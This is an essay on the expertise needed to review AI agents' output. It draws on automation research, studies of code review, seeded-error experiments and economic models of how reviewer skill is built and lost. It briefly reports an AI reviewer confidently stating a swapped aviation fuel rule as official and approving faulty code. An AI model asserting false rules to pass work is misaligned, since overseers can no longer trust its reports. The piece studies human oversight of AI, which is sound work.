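# The expertise needed to check AI agents' work, and the future supply of people who have it

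## What it means to review an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps with little direction along the way, using tools to do things like edit files and run code. A person describes the job in a few sentences, and minutes or hours later the agent returns finished work, such as a repaired program, an analysis of sales figures or a draft report. Review is a person's examination of that work to decide whether to accept, correct or reject it. Verification is broader and means establishing that work is correct by any method, such as a person's review, an automatic test, a formal proof or a check by a second AI system.

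Programming is the clearest example of what people give an agent and what they get back. Park, Arvi and colleagues explain in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) that a coding agent given a task description plans its own approach, explores the existing code, runs commands and changes several files. It usually returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code that take effect only when someone merges them. A data analyst may instead get a notebook, a document that mixes code, its output and commentary. An office worker may get a report with figures and references.

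To judge an agent's work, a reviewer first needs to know what was asked for, including requirements nobody wrote down. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that verification has to cover implicit constraints as well as explicit requirements. The reviewer then works out why the agent took its approach, such as why it chose a particular file or statistical test, and looks for errors. Omissions are harder to see. Suppose an agent drops every sale with a missing date before computing an average. The arithmetic is right and the chart looks fine, so only a reviewer who knows that one branch office never fills in dates will notice that its sales are missing.

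Wang and colleagues compared agents' code changes with reference solutions on a standard set of programming problems and found that the agents' changes were consistently longer, which gives reviewers more to read. Agents also often write the tests for their own code, so the tests aren't independent evidence that it works. The reviewer has to check whether they test for what the user wanted.

The last part of review is taking responsibility for the work one approves. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewed its own staff, one engineer foresaw "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes" (Anthropic, 2025). Automation has long carried the risk that people will be responsible for work they don't understand. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn against arrangements in which a human expert has no real control over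 the outcome and is included only to take the blame.

Reviewing is taking up a growing share of engineers' work. According to the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. The average engineer's daily code output from July to September was over 45 times the 2024 level. This increase doesn't show how much more code engineers now read, because the filing does not define a contribution and lists reviewing code among the things Claude does.

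Anthropic is not a typical employer, but people elsewhere also check agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who reviewed an agent's pull request was the developer who had given the agent the task, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. The paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so it is unclear whether human review is becoming more or less rigorous.

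### Three different shortages

Complaints that there are "not enough reviewers" run together three separate problems.

One problem is a shortage of reviewers' time. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so the review queue grows. Even a team of experts can have this problem, and more staff or smaller changes would relieve it.

A reviewer who has enough time but lacks skill can read all of the work and still not see what is wrong with it. This is mainly a problem for junior reviewers, who have little experience doing the kind of work they check, while senior reviewers have a lot. The dividing line varies between studies. Park and colleagues, for instance, counted developers as "experienced" if they had at least three years of professional work or graduate research, and their 19 participants had between 3 and 26 years.

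The remaining problem is a future shortage of people able to review agents' work once today's senior reviewers have left. This problem can grow while everything still looks fine, because the senior reviewers are still there to catch the errors.

Reviewers can be short of time or short of skill, and fixing one shortage can worsen the other. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents take over routine triage and preliminary review, so that human judgment goes where it is scarce. It then concedes that automation can leave people responsible for the rare, difficult cases while depriving them of the routine practice they need to handle them. Giving the easy reviews to agents therefore saves time now but may reduce skill later. The worry about expertise is about skill, both present and future. Time matters mainly because a rushed reviewer can miss the same mistake as an unskilled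 one.

### Bainbridge's operators

The worry predates AI agents by four decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the human operator, who mostly had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

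Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings the output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. A once-skilled operator who has since spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

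Knowledge of how the plant behaves has a similar weakness. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve what they use often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The people monitoring automated plants at the time had once run plants by hand. In a single sentence, the paper reports "some concern" that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. It gives no data on those generations.

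Bainbridge doubted that an unskilled person could even monitor the plant. When almost nothing happens, a highly motivated person still cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. A deeper difficulty is that the operator has to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis a human can accept or reject the computer's decision.

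Bainbridge proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training would have to teach general strategies. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might therefore need the most spending on training.

Only part of this carries over to someone reading a pull request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) classes Bainbridge's paper as directional evidence only, because it is industrial, predates modern AI, and applies to code review only by analogy. The analogy is weak for reflexes and vigilance, since a code reviewer does not have to watch a dial or react within seconds, and can run the program again or come back to it the next day. Bainbridge concluded that people who work without time pressure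 can be impressive problem solvers. But the point about knowledge that grows only through use applies even without time pressure, and it is the one that writers on AI agents have taken up.

### The argument as a chain

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, restate the argument for agents. People who delegate may lose the ability to do a task "or judge them accurately", and newcomers who never get the simple tasks may never develop the judgment that oversight requires. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" among its engineers: using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that heavy use may wear away. Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk to software developers, applied a nearly identical phrase to the training of junior engineers. Taken apart, the argument has four links:

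1. Checking work takes skill close to that of doing it.
2. People get that skill by doing the work.
3. Agents are taking over the work on which newcomers practise.
4. So fewer people will later be able to check.

The first link is somewhat plausible from everyday experience. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior engineer might propose. Only someone with experience would have recognised the problem. But the link does not hold where a correct result is easy to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues place formal proofs at one end of a scale of verifiability and open-ended research at the other, and many of Anthropic's engineers already choose what to delegate by how easily they can check it. The link would also fail if checking were a separate skill that people could have without being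 able to do the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes "verification competence" from expertise in the economists' sense, though it says people need both.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers place mistakes in a piece of work and count how many of them junior and senior reviewers find. Surveys are weaker evidence. In one cited by Wang and colleagues, less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' output, but how difficult they found it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

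A reviewer's trust in the agent, as well as their skill, can affect whether they catch a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A senior reviewer who has come to trust an agent may approve a flaw they would have noticed in a colleague's work. Experiments on missed errors therefore have to distinguish reviewers who lacked the skill to see the mistake from those who didn't look for it.

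Anthropic's engineers disagree about the second link. One senior engineer uses AI mostly where the right answer is already familiar to them. They credit that familiarity to having learned "the hard way", and think a beginner would now need a lot of deliberate effort to develop it. Another said that engineers who debug by hand read a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help with the problem, but learn how the system works as they read. They lose that learning when Claude goes straight to the fault. Others say they learn faster with AI, and one noted that junior colleagues get better answers when they take their questions to Claude.

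The link would break only if people could acquire the same judgment another way, such as through courses, simulators, conversation with an AI system, or reviewing itself. Reviewing is a plausible route, since Agarwal and colleagues list passing on knowledge and bringing in newcomers among the established purposes of code review, alongside finding defects. Experiments on learning can test parts of this. In one, Anthropic gave some participants an AI assistant during a 35-minute programming task, then quizzed everyone without it. The quiz included questions on debugging because people need that skill to detect faulty AI code. However, the help came from an assistant in a sidebar, not an agent working alone, and the whole session lasted 75 minutes, so a design like this can't measure the effects of years of practice or of missing practice.

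The third link concerns entry-level work, the simpler tasks that newcomers usually get and learn from. Tomašev and colleagues argue that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that these are the tasks most likely to go to agents, at least in the short term. This link would not hold if employers kept giving such tasks to newcomers, or if agents created enough new work for them to practise on. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, and a senior engineer there thought the tools led juniors to take on bolder projects.

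Payroll and hiring records are the natural place to look, but they only count jobs. A junior developer who passes every task to an agent looks the same in the payroll as one who does the work by hand. AI is also only one possible cause when junior employment falls, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists others: interest rates, the correction after companies hired too many people from 2021 on, and changes to the tax code.

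Even if the first three links hold, the conclusion can fail, because the need for human reviewers may shrink along with the supply. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents already meet every goal of code review at least as well as people do, and that having agents write code and humans review it is a dead end. If that is right, a shortage of human reviewers would do little harm. But the paper also argues that a person reading changes on a screen is badly placed to catch the errors that AI-generated code may contain, which supports the worry.

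Less drastic solutions are possible. People may regain skills when they need them, as one Anthropic engineer expects to. Employers may pay for the training that workers used to get free on the job. Or some skills may stop mattering. When higher-level programming languages took over the handling of computer memory, most engineers lost their deep understanding of it, and the profession carried on. Researchers can use economic models to work out when firms would train too few reviewers, and long-run records to see what happens to people's abilities after years of working with AI. Direct observation will take longer, because agent-written pull requests became a concern only in 2025 and the people who started their careers then are still junior.

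## When checking a task takes the skill to do it

Checking some tasks takes nearly as much skill as doing them, while checking others takes almost none. The difference depends mostly on what the reviewer can compare the work with. A reviewer can test some answers without understanding how someone reached them. Other answers can be compared only with the reviewer's own knowledge, and a reviewer who lacks that knowledge can read every line and still not know whether the work is right.

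### What the reviewer can compare the work with

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses prime factoring to show how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. Finding two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, because the checker only has to multiply them. The checker needs no number theory, and it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician, an agent or a guess.

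Only specialists used to be able to check difficult proofs, because only they could follow them. A proof assistant such as Lean makes part of that job mechanical. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every line follows from the axioms or earlier lines by fixed rules. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger. At 9/4, multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n to the power 2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do it with fewer. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's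 paper comes with a Lean formalisation of the exponent, so researchers can accept 9/4 without following the argument.

A mathematician still has to read the formal statement that Lean checked. Lean confirms that the proof establishes that statement, but not that the statement defines the exponent as mathematicians mean it, down to which operations count. Judging that is much easier than finding the proof. People can also take a result to mean more than it does, and Lean's check won't reveal this. OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim was narrower than the one in the company's announcement.

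*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available for the output of AI research systems. Formal provers come first, followed by software tests and physical experiments, while human judgment and the opinion of another AI model are near the bottom. Even an experiment needs someone who can interpret its results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, and later scrutiny focused on whether it had correctly identified what it had made.

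Software tests are easy to run, but they check only what somebody thought to specify. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) describes an agent that writes a function for splitting a list into pages and tests it on the first two pages of a ten-item list. Both tests pass, but the function fails when the list divides exactly into pages and the caller works out the last page from the total. Neither test covers that case, so a reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

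Some work breaks a convention that doesn't show in the output, so the reviewer has to know the convention or know to look it up. Other work has nothing to be checked against at the time of review. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. A sales forecast or a plan for restructuring a large program also can't be checked against results right away. The reviewer can examine the reasoning and compare it with earlier cases, but even an expert may approve something that later turns out badly.

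### A premium that is wrong by 2.74

The worry about junior reviewers applies most to errors of convention, because work containing them can look finished and correct. Suppose an insurer charges 3,660 for a year's cover in a leap year, and the customer cancels after 100 days. The insurer's convention is to divide by the actual number of days in the year, 366, so each day costs 10 and the customer owes 1,000. An agent writes code that divides by 365 and gets 1,002.74.

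Nothing about that figure looks wrong. The code gives the right answer in an ordinary year, so tests based on last year's cancellations would probably pass. A reviewer has to know the contract's rule to find the fault, but needs little programming skill, since a beginner could write the whole function. Nobody can tell from the code alone that it has a bug, because the same code and its answer of 1,002.74 would be correct if the contract had prescribed a fixed 365-day year.

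A careful reviewer who knows nothing about insurance still has one way to find the error, which is to test a policy that runs for the whole leap year. The code calculates a charge of 3,670.03, which would look odd to anyone because it is more than the annual premium. But the reviewer has to think of running that test, and people tend to develop the habit of trying extreme cases after one has caused them trouble.

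### Experiments with seeded errors of convention

Zietsman tested this kind of mistake, including the 365-day premium, in three small experiments. The results show how a reviewer with broad knowledge of programming performs when spotting the error requires knowledge from another field. They don't compare junior with senior reviewers, because the reviewers were AI models.

Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted error. A model reviewed each function five times with a neutral prompt and no specification (a written statement of what the code must do). For comparison, Zietsman ran each function against scenarios written in advance. A scenario is a specification that a computer can execute, such as "given ten items and a page size of five, page 1 contains items 6 through 10", with pages numbered from 0.

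The first experiment used textbook programming errors, such as a mishandled leap-year rule and a loop that stops at the wrong point. Claude found all five every time. In the second, the errors broke conventions of insurance, tax, aviation, start-up investment and bond markets. Claude caught the 365-day divisor in all five reviews. Zietsman attributes this to a fixed 365 in code being a familiar warning sign to programmers, so the error could be spotted in the code even though it didn't show in the output. The tax and aviation errors also left traces, and Claude found them every time. It found the investment error in four reviews out of five.

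Claude never found the bond-market error in five reviews. The function estimated interest rates between two known dates along a straight line, but that market's convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. Each time, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted and then declared the code correct.

The third experiment had four AI reviewers and five new errors. Two, Claude and Amazon Q, used models from Anthropic, so the reviewers were not fully independent. The table shows the number of reviews out of five in which each reviewer found the error.

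| Seeded error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| External cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit of a ship's number calculated in the wrong order | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in an electricity billing rule | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

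Together the models found the error in 57 of 100 reviews. The rule about diagnoses comes from published guidelines for coding hospital records, and the models missed the error involving it in all 20 reviews. Claude did worse than miss the fuel error. In all five of its reviews, it stated the swapped times as the official rule and used them to conclude that the code was right.

The scenarios caught every error in all three experiments, but the comparison favors specifications, as Zietsman acknowledges, because whoever wrote the scenarios already knew where the errors were. Better evidence comes from the first run of the second experiment, where the comments describing each function accidentally stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the comment. Zietsman discarded that run and started again with neutral comments, but doesn't report how many errors Claude had found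 with the original ones. Small clues also mattered. Amazon Q found the gas-day error five times out of five when the code contained an unused line that hinted at it, and twice out of five after Zietsman removed the line. The experiments included too few functions and reviews for the exact rates to mean much.

The experiments suggest a narrower version of the first link, in which human reviewers need only the part of the skill that the error depends on. That may not be the part that takes longest to learn. Someone who codes hospital records for a living could probably spot the diagnosis error after hearing what the function does, even if they can't program. A programmer with twenty years' experience, but little in that field, might miss it.

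An expert who writes a specification supplies the missing knowledge once instead of at every review, but somebody still has to know the rule to write it down. AI can help with the writing. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which practitioners reported that drafting scenarios automatically often saved a full developer-day per feature. People still have to review those scenarios, because a wrong one produces tests that pass when the code behaves wrongly. Experts work on the specification instead of the code, and may have less to read.

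### Judging and doing

The psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that the skills that make someone competent in a field are often "the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". For example, someone who can't write a grammatical sentence can't reliably recognise one.

The paper is famous for a different finding, that people who score badly on a test greatly overestimate their scores. Researchers still argue about how much of that pattern is real. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues that it is a statistical artefact, because a person's test score is part of both quantities being compared. This objection does not apply to the separate evidence on review, which concerns people marking someone else's work.

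Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell University students a grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they asked 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top to each grade five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top group and 0.37 for the bottom group, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The weak students were clearly worse judges but still did better than chance, and the strong students were far from perfect.

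In another experiment, they tried to show that skill causes good judgment. They had 140 students solve ten logic puzzles, then gave half of them a training packet that took about ten minutes. All the students then went back over their own answers and marked which were right. Among students who had started in the bottom quarter, those with training classified 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those without. The effect is large, but students in that quarter had solved only 0.3 puzzles on average, so anyone who learned from the packet that their whole approach was mistaken could score well by marking everything wrong. That is a different task from finding one bad line in a mostly correct program.

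The graders in the grammar study also had no answer key. With one, both groups could have graded almost perfectly, and this is where Wei's argument comes in. Wei, an AI researcher, points out that preparation can make checking much easier. Anyone with the answer to a competition problem can mark a solution, and a good set of tests can replace a tedious reading of code. "Verifier's law" is Wei's name for a claim about training: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five things help:

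- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest at the tasks that need skilled reviewers least. People would then spend their review time on work that meets few of the five conditions, such as an analysis whose quality depends on the choice of question. Wei also names tasks where checking takes as long as the work itself, such as following someone else's data-processing code. Wei is less convincing in saying that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, because a layperson can see whether the photographs load but not whether a stranger could read private messages.

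John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with the broader idea that verifying is generally easier than producing. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes that view to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and uses household goods as evidence against it. Wentworth argues that thorough research into a keyboard, fridge or chair will usually reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws because they don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects work that people delegate to AI to have similar unnoticed flaws.

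Two of Wentworth's other examples are closer to office work. In the first, a contractor returns a large piece of code, and the client wants to know whether it does what they wanted and has no security holes. Formal verification could in principle check this, but writing down what the client wants in a formal language takes at least as much effort as writing the code. In the second, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that launches only once and fails if any part fails. After the product fails, the worker who made one connector still can't tell whether it caused the failure.

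Part of the disagreement comes from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that most problems are. Wentworth thinks most practical problems lie outside NP, since nobody can write a precise test for "the best fridge for me". A reader replied that choosing a fridge is not a formal problem at all. That seems right, so the theory gives little support to either side.

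Another reply to Wentworth explains why reviewing code can be harder than writing it. Writers can keep to methods they understand, but reviewers have to deal with whatever they are sent. For instance, it is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but no general method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. A reviewer can send back anything too hard to follow, and agents can rewrite their work with little effort. This helps with confusing code, but not with the bond-market function, which was so short and clear that the reviewer had no reason to send it back.

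In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, also an alignment researcher, defends the idea that evaluation is easier. Leike concedes that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but argues that if another AI model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. That is often true of a specific fault, but to approve the whole program, a reviewer needs some assurance that no serious faults remain, and confirming a list of known ones doesn't provide it. Checking even a specific fault can require the missing knowledge. A reviewer told that the code divides by 365 still has to know how many days the contract counts in a year.

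These positions conflict less than they seem to. Wei's applies where someone has prepared a test or an answer key that captures what matters. Kruger and Dunning's fits work that a reviewer must judge from their own knowledge of the rules, such as the logic of a program or the choice of a statistical test. Wentworth's is strongest where the client can't say exactly what they want, or where a flaw stays hidden in ordinary use. It is weaker where an imperfect result is acceptable. A buyer can be satisfied with an imperfect fridge, and a manager can use a report with a clumsy paragraph, but it would be dangerous to tolerate similar flaws in software that controls a medical device.

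### Judging a field from outside

Kruger and Dunning noted exceptions to their argument that judging work takes the skill to do it, such as basketball coaches who can't dunk and appraisers of calligraphy who lack the steady hand to write it. They reasoned that these tasks also require physical skill, which knowledge alone doesn't supply. In fields like grammar and logic, they thought, understanding the rules is nearly the same as being able to apply them.

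The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans go further in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), where they defend "interactional expertise", which people acquire by talking with practitioners for a long time without doing the work. Someone who has it can't do the work, but their understanding can be as good as a practitioner's when making technical judgments. Collins and Evans think peer review and grant review would be impossible without it, because reviewers often judge work they don't do. If they are right, the first link is too strong even for intellectual work.

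Their main example is Collins, who began to study physicists searching for gravitational waves in the mid-1990s. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether the physicists understood noise well enough to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required precision and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", a way of running the instrument that the large detectors would need. It had not. Collins couldn't have built the machine, but then asked, as a good reviewer would, whether power-recycling could add new sources of noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he regarded that as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one.

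After nearly a decade in the field, Collins also passed a test in which judges tried to tell Collins's written answers from those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the answers. The test therefore shows that Collins could discuss the physics convincingly, but not whether Collins could have found an error in a calculation. There is some reason to doubt that Collins could have, because Collins later tried to work out certain principles of the data analysis alone, disagreed with the physicists, and came to describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

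In Physics World's *spot the physicist*, a reviewer of Collins and Evans's work rejected the claim about peer review, preferring to have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist with interactional expertise. The physicist can follow the mathematics but may not know which problems worry the specialists. The sociologist knows that but can't check the equations. Much of an agent's work needs both kinds of review. A sociologist like Collins might review a research plan or a proposed design well but a 2,000-line code change badly.

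Interactional expertise is also a doubtful shortcut for junior reviewers, since Collins needed years of conversation with practitioners to acquire it. Collins and Evans suggest that it would fade or become distorted without continued contact with practitioners, though they say this needs testing. If they are right, a profession with few practitioners would also have trouble producing people who can judge its work without doing it. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. Agents write clear explanations of their own work, and a junior reviewer could easily mistake following the explanation for being able to judge the result.

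### Why a slightly better checker may do worse work

Even a person who can check an agent's work may decide that careful checking isn't worth the effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that decision. A worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the results. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand. For a delegated task,

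chance of a correct result = a + (1 − a) × c × h

where a is the chance that the AI gets it right, c is the chance that the worker catches an AI error, and h is the chance that the worker gets it right by hand. More effort raises c, but each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. Workers also differ in how many errors they catch for the same effort.

The paper illustrates the model with invented values. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Delegating has no cost by itself, and full checking effort has a cost of 1.

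Take two workers who both find the task fairly easy, so that doing it by hand costs each of them 1.2 in effort. The only difference is that, with full effort, the first would catch 35.1% of the AI's errors and the second 35.9%. The formulas then give these results:

| | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's payoff from doing the task by hand | 3.300 | 3.300 |
| Worker's payoff from delegating, with the best amount of checking | 3.297 | 3.319 |
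| Best choice for the worker | By hand | Delegate |
| Chance of a correct result | 75% | 71.8% |
| Value to the employer | 7.14 | 6.45 |

The second worker is better at checking but produces worse results, even though neither worker has a bias or a false belief about the AI. The second worker slightly prefers delegating with moderate checking, which catches about 26% of the AI's errors, to working by hand. For the worker, the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes because the employer bears most of the loss from them. With these values, the employer gains from delegation only if the worker could catch roughly 44% of errors with full effort.

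The jump occurs because, for any given level of checking, each additional task the worker delegates changes their total payoff by the same amount. If that amount is slightly negative, the best choice is to delegate nothing, and if it is slightly positive, to delegate everything. A tiny difference in ability can therefore switch the best choice between working by hand and delegating everything. Among people who already delegate, the amount of checking changes gradually with ability, so the model doesn't predict that a careful reviewer will suddenly stop checking.

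However, workers who are poor at checking can switch directly from doing a task by hand to delegating it without checking. With the same values, someone who would catch only a sixth of the errors with full effort does the task by hand if the manual cost is 1.35. If it is 1.45, they delegate without checking, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. Better AI can cause the same switch. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker whose manual cost is 1.2 stops working by hand and accepts whatever the AI returns, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

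Huang and colleagues find that the sudden switch becomes gradual if delegation has its own cost, which rises with the share of work delegated. Delegation still harms the employer under a range of conditions. That range grows if workers overestimate the AI, which is one way to model automation bias, and shrinks if the employer can observe checking and pay for it.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real records. Their example is a clinician who read medical images with and without diagnostic software, though the software was not an agent. Over 38 cases, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the software's output, and worked about a third faster with it. The software alone agreed with the experts 36.8% of the time. The calculation assumes that the clinician fully delegated each case and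 then checked the result, which would mean they caught about 9% of the software's errors. This is an illustration with one person, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of the model.

The model treats skill at checking and skill at doing as separate quantities, so it doesn't show whether people who have one usually have the other. But skill at doing still matters in the basic version, because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, and catching the error helps only when their own attempt succeeds.

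## Economic models of how reviewers are trained and lost

Huang and colleagues take each worker's skill at checking as given. Other economists have modelled where such skill comes from and how automation could cut off the supply. Novices might lose the practice that builds experience, keep their jobs but learn from weaker mentors, or find that nobody gains by training them any more. These models show what would follow from certain assumptions but don't test them, and most of the numbers below are illustrations rather than estimates.

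### When practice disappears

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat human checking as the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI agents. Agents keep getting cheaper, while the time people have for checking stays about the same. The cost of verifying a piece of work is

c_H = w(S) × t_fb / S

where S is the stock of human experience, w(S) is the pay of people with that much experience, and t_fb is the feedback time, meaning how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. A test can expose a bug in minutes, but a sales forecast may take months to prove wrong. Suppose checking one item costs 200. If the feedback time doubles, the cost rises to 400. It also rises to 400 if experience halves and pay stays the same.

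But pay might fall too, and if it fell in proportion to experience, the cost of checking wouldn't change. The formula also assumes that inexperienced reviewers eventually check the work correctly, only at a higher cost. That describes a shortage of time better than a shortage of skill. Zietsman's AI reviewers would probably have kept missing the hospital-coding error no matter how many more reviews someone paid for.

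The stock of experience changes according to

dS/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

The left side is the speed at which the stock grows or shrinks. The symbols on the right are:

- T_e, the time people spend in education;
- T_m, the time they spend on measurable work, which includes the routine tasks that newcomers practise on;
- T_sim, the time they spend on simulated practice, such as exercises generated by an AI system;
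- σ, the value of an hour of simulated practice compared with an hour of real work;
- γ, the weight of education in building experience, which leaves a weight of 1 − γ for practice;
- δ, how efficiently people turn all this time into experience;
- d, the share of the stock that disappears each year, for instance because people retire or forget.

When agents take over routine work, T_m falls, so fewer people build up experience and S shrinks. Checking then gets more expensive just as there is more agent-written work to check. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

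The "codifier's curse" affects people who are already experts. They write down what they know, or correct an AI system's mistakes, and their employer uses the result to train the system that replaces them. The insurance expert who records the leap-year rule in a specification helps today's reviewers, but also makes it easier to do without insurance experts. Each expert may have good reasons to do this. Whether it harms review depends on how much of their knowledge they write down. If they write down all of it, nobody needs them to check that kind of work. But an employer may let the expert go when only the common cases have been recorded, and then need them for an uncommon one.

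### A worked example of the missing junior loop

Suppose education and practice have been steady for a long time, and then agents take over 80% of the routine work. If γ is 0.3, practice has a weight of 0.7. In the long run, the stock settles where gains equal losses, so it is proportional to practice raised to the power 0.7. Since 0.2^0.7 is about 0.32, the stock falls to about 32% of its old level.

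Now suppose people spend all the lost hours on simulated practice, and each simulated hour is worth half an hour of real work. Effective practice is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 of what it was, and the stock settles at 0.6^0.7, or about 70%. To get back to 100%, people would need two simulated hours for every real hour they lost.

The decline is slow. If the stock loses 5% a year, half of the adjustment takes about 14 years:

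| Years after the change | Stock without simulated practice | Stock with simulated practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 85% | 93% |
| 14 | 66% | 85% |
| 30 | 47% | 77% |
| Long run | 32% | 70% |

A profession that will eventually lose two-thirds of its experience has lost only 6% after two years, and a survey of review quality at that point could easily find nothing wrong. The speed of the decline depends on d, the share of the stock lost each year. In a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly and d is 15%, half of the eventual loss would occur in less than five years.

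The results also depend heavily on the other assumptions. With γ at 0.7 instead of 0.3, the same loss of practice leaves 62% of the stock rather than 32%. With γ at 0.3, schools and universities could make up for the lost practice only by increasing the time spent in education about 43-fold, an absurd figure that follows directly from the form of the equation. If practice and simulated practice both fell to zero, the stock would eventually disappear however much education people had. The equation assumes that practice creates expertise, so the 32% can't be evidence that it does. Experiments on learning with and without AI are a better guide to whether practice builds skill at checking, and only trials of simulated practice can show what σ is.

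S also combines everyone's experience into a single number. A profession whose seniors remain highly skilled but have no successors could have the same S as one with many moderately skilled people. The first can still review its hardest work today, but the second may not be able to.

### When checking stops being worth it

A shrinking stock of experience matters most if it leads people to give up checking. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives a simple rule for when that happens. Checking is worth doing when

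g × Δq ≥ c_v

where g is how reliably an inspection can tell good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c_v is the cost of inspecting one item. Cao is mainly interested in telling work that took years of human learning from cheap imitations, but the rule applies equally well to finding errors. Cao suggests that if fewer juniors gain deep experience, there will be fewer people who can evaluate work and checking will cost more, though the paper doesn't model this step.

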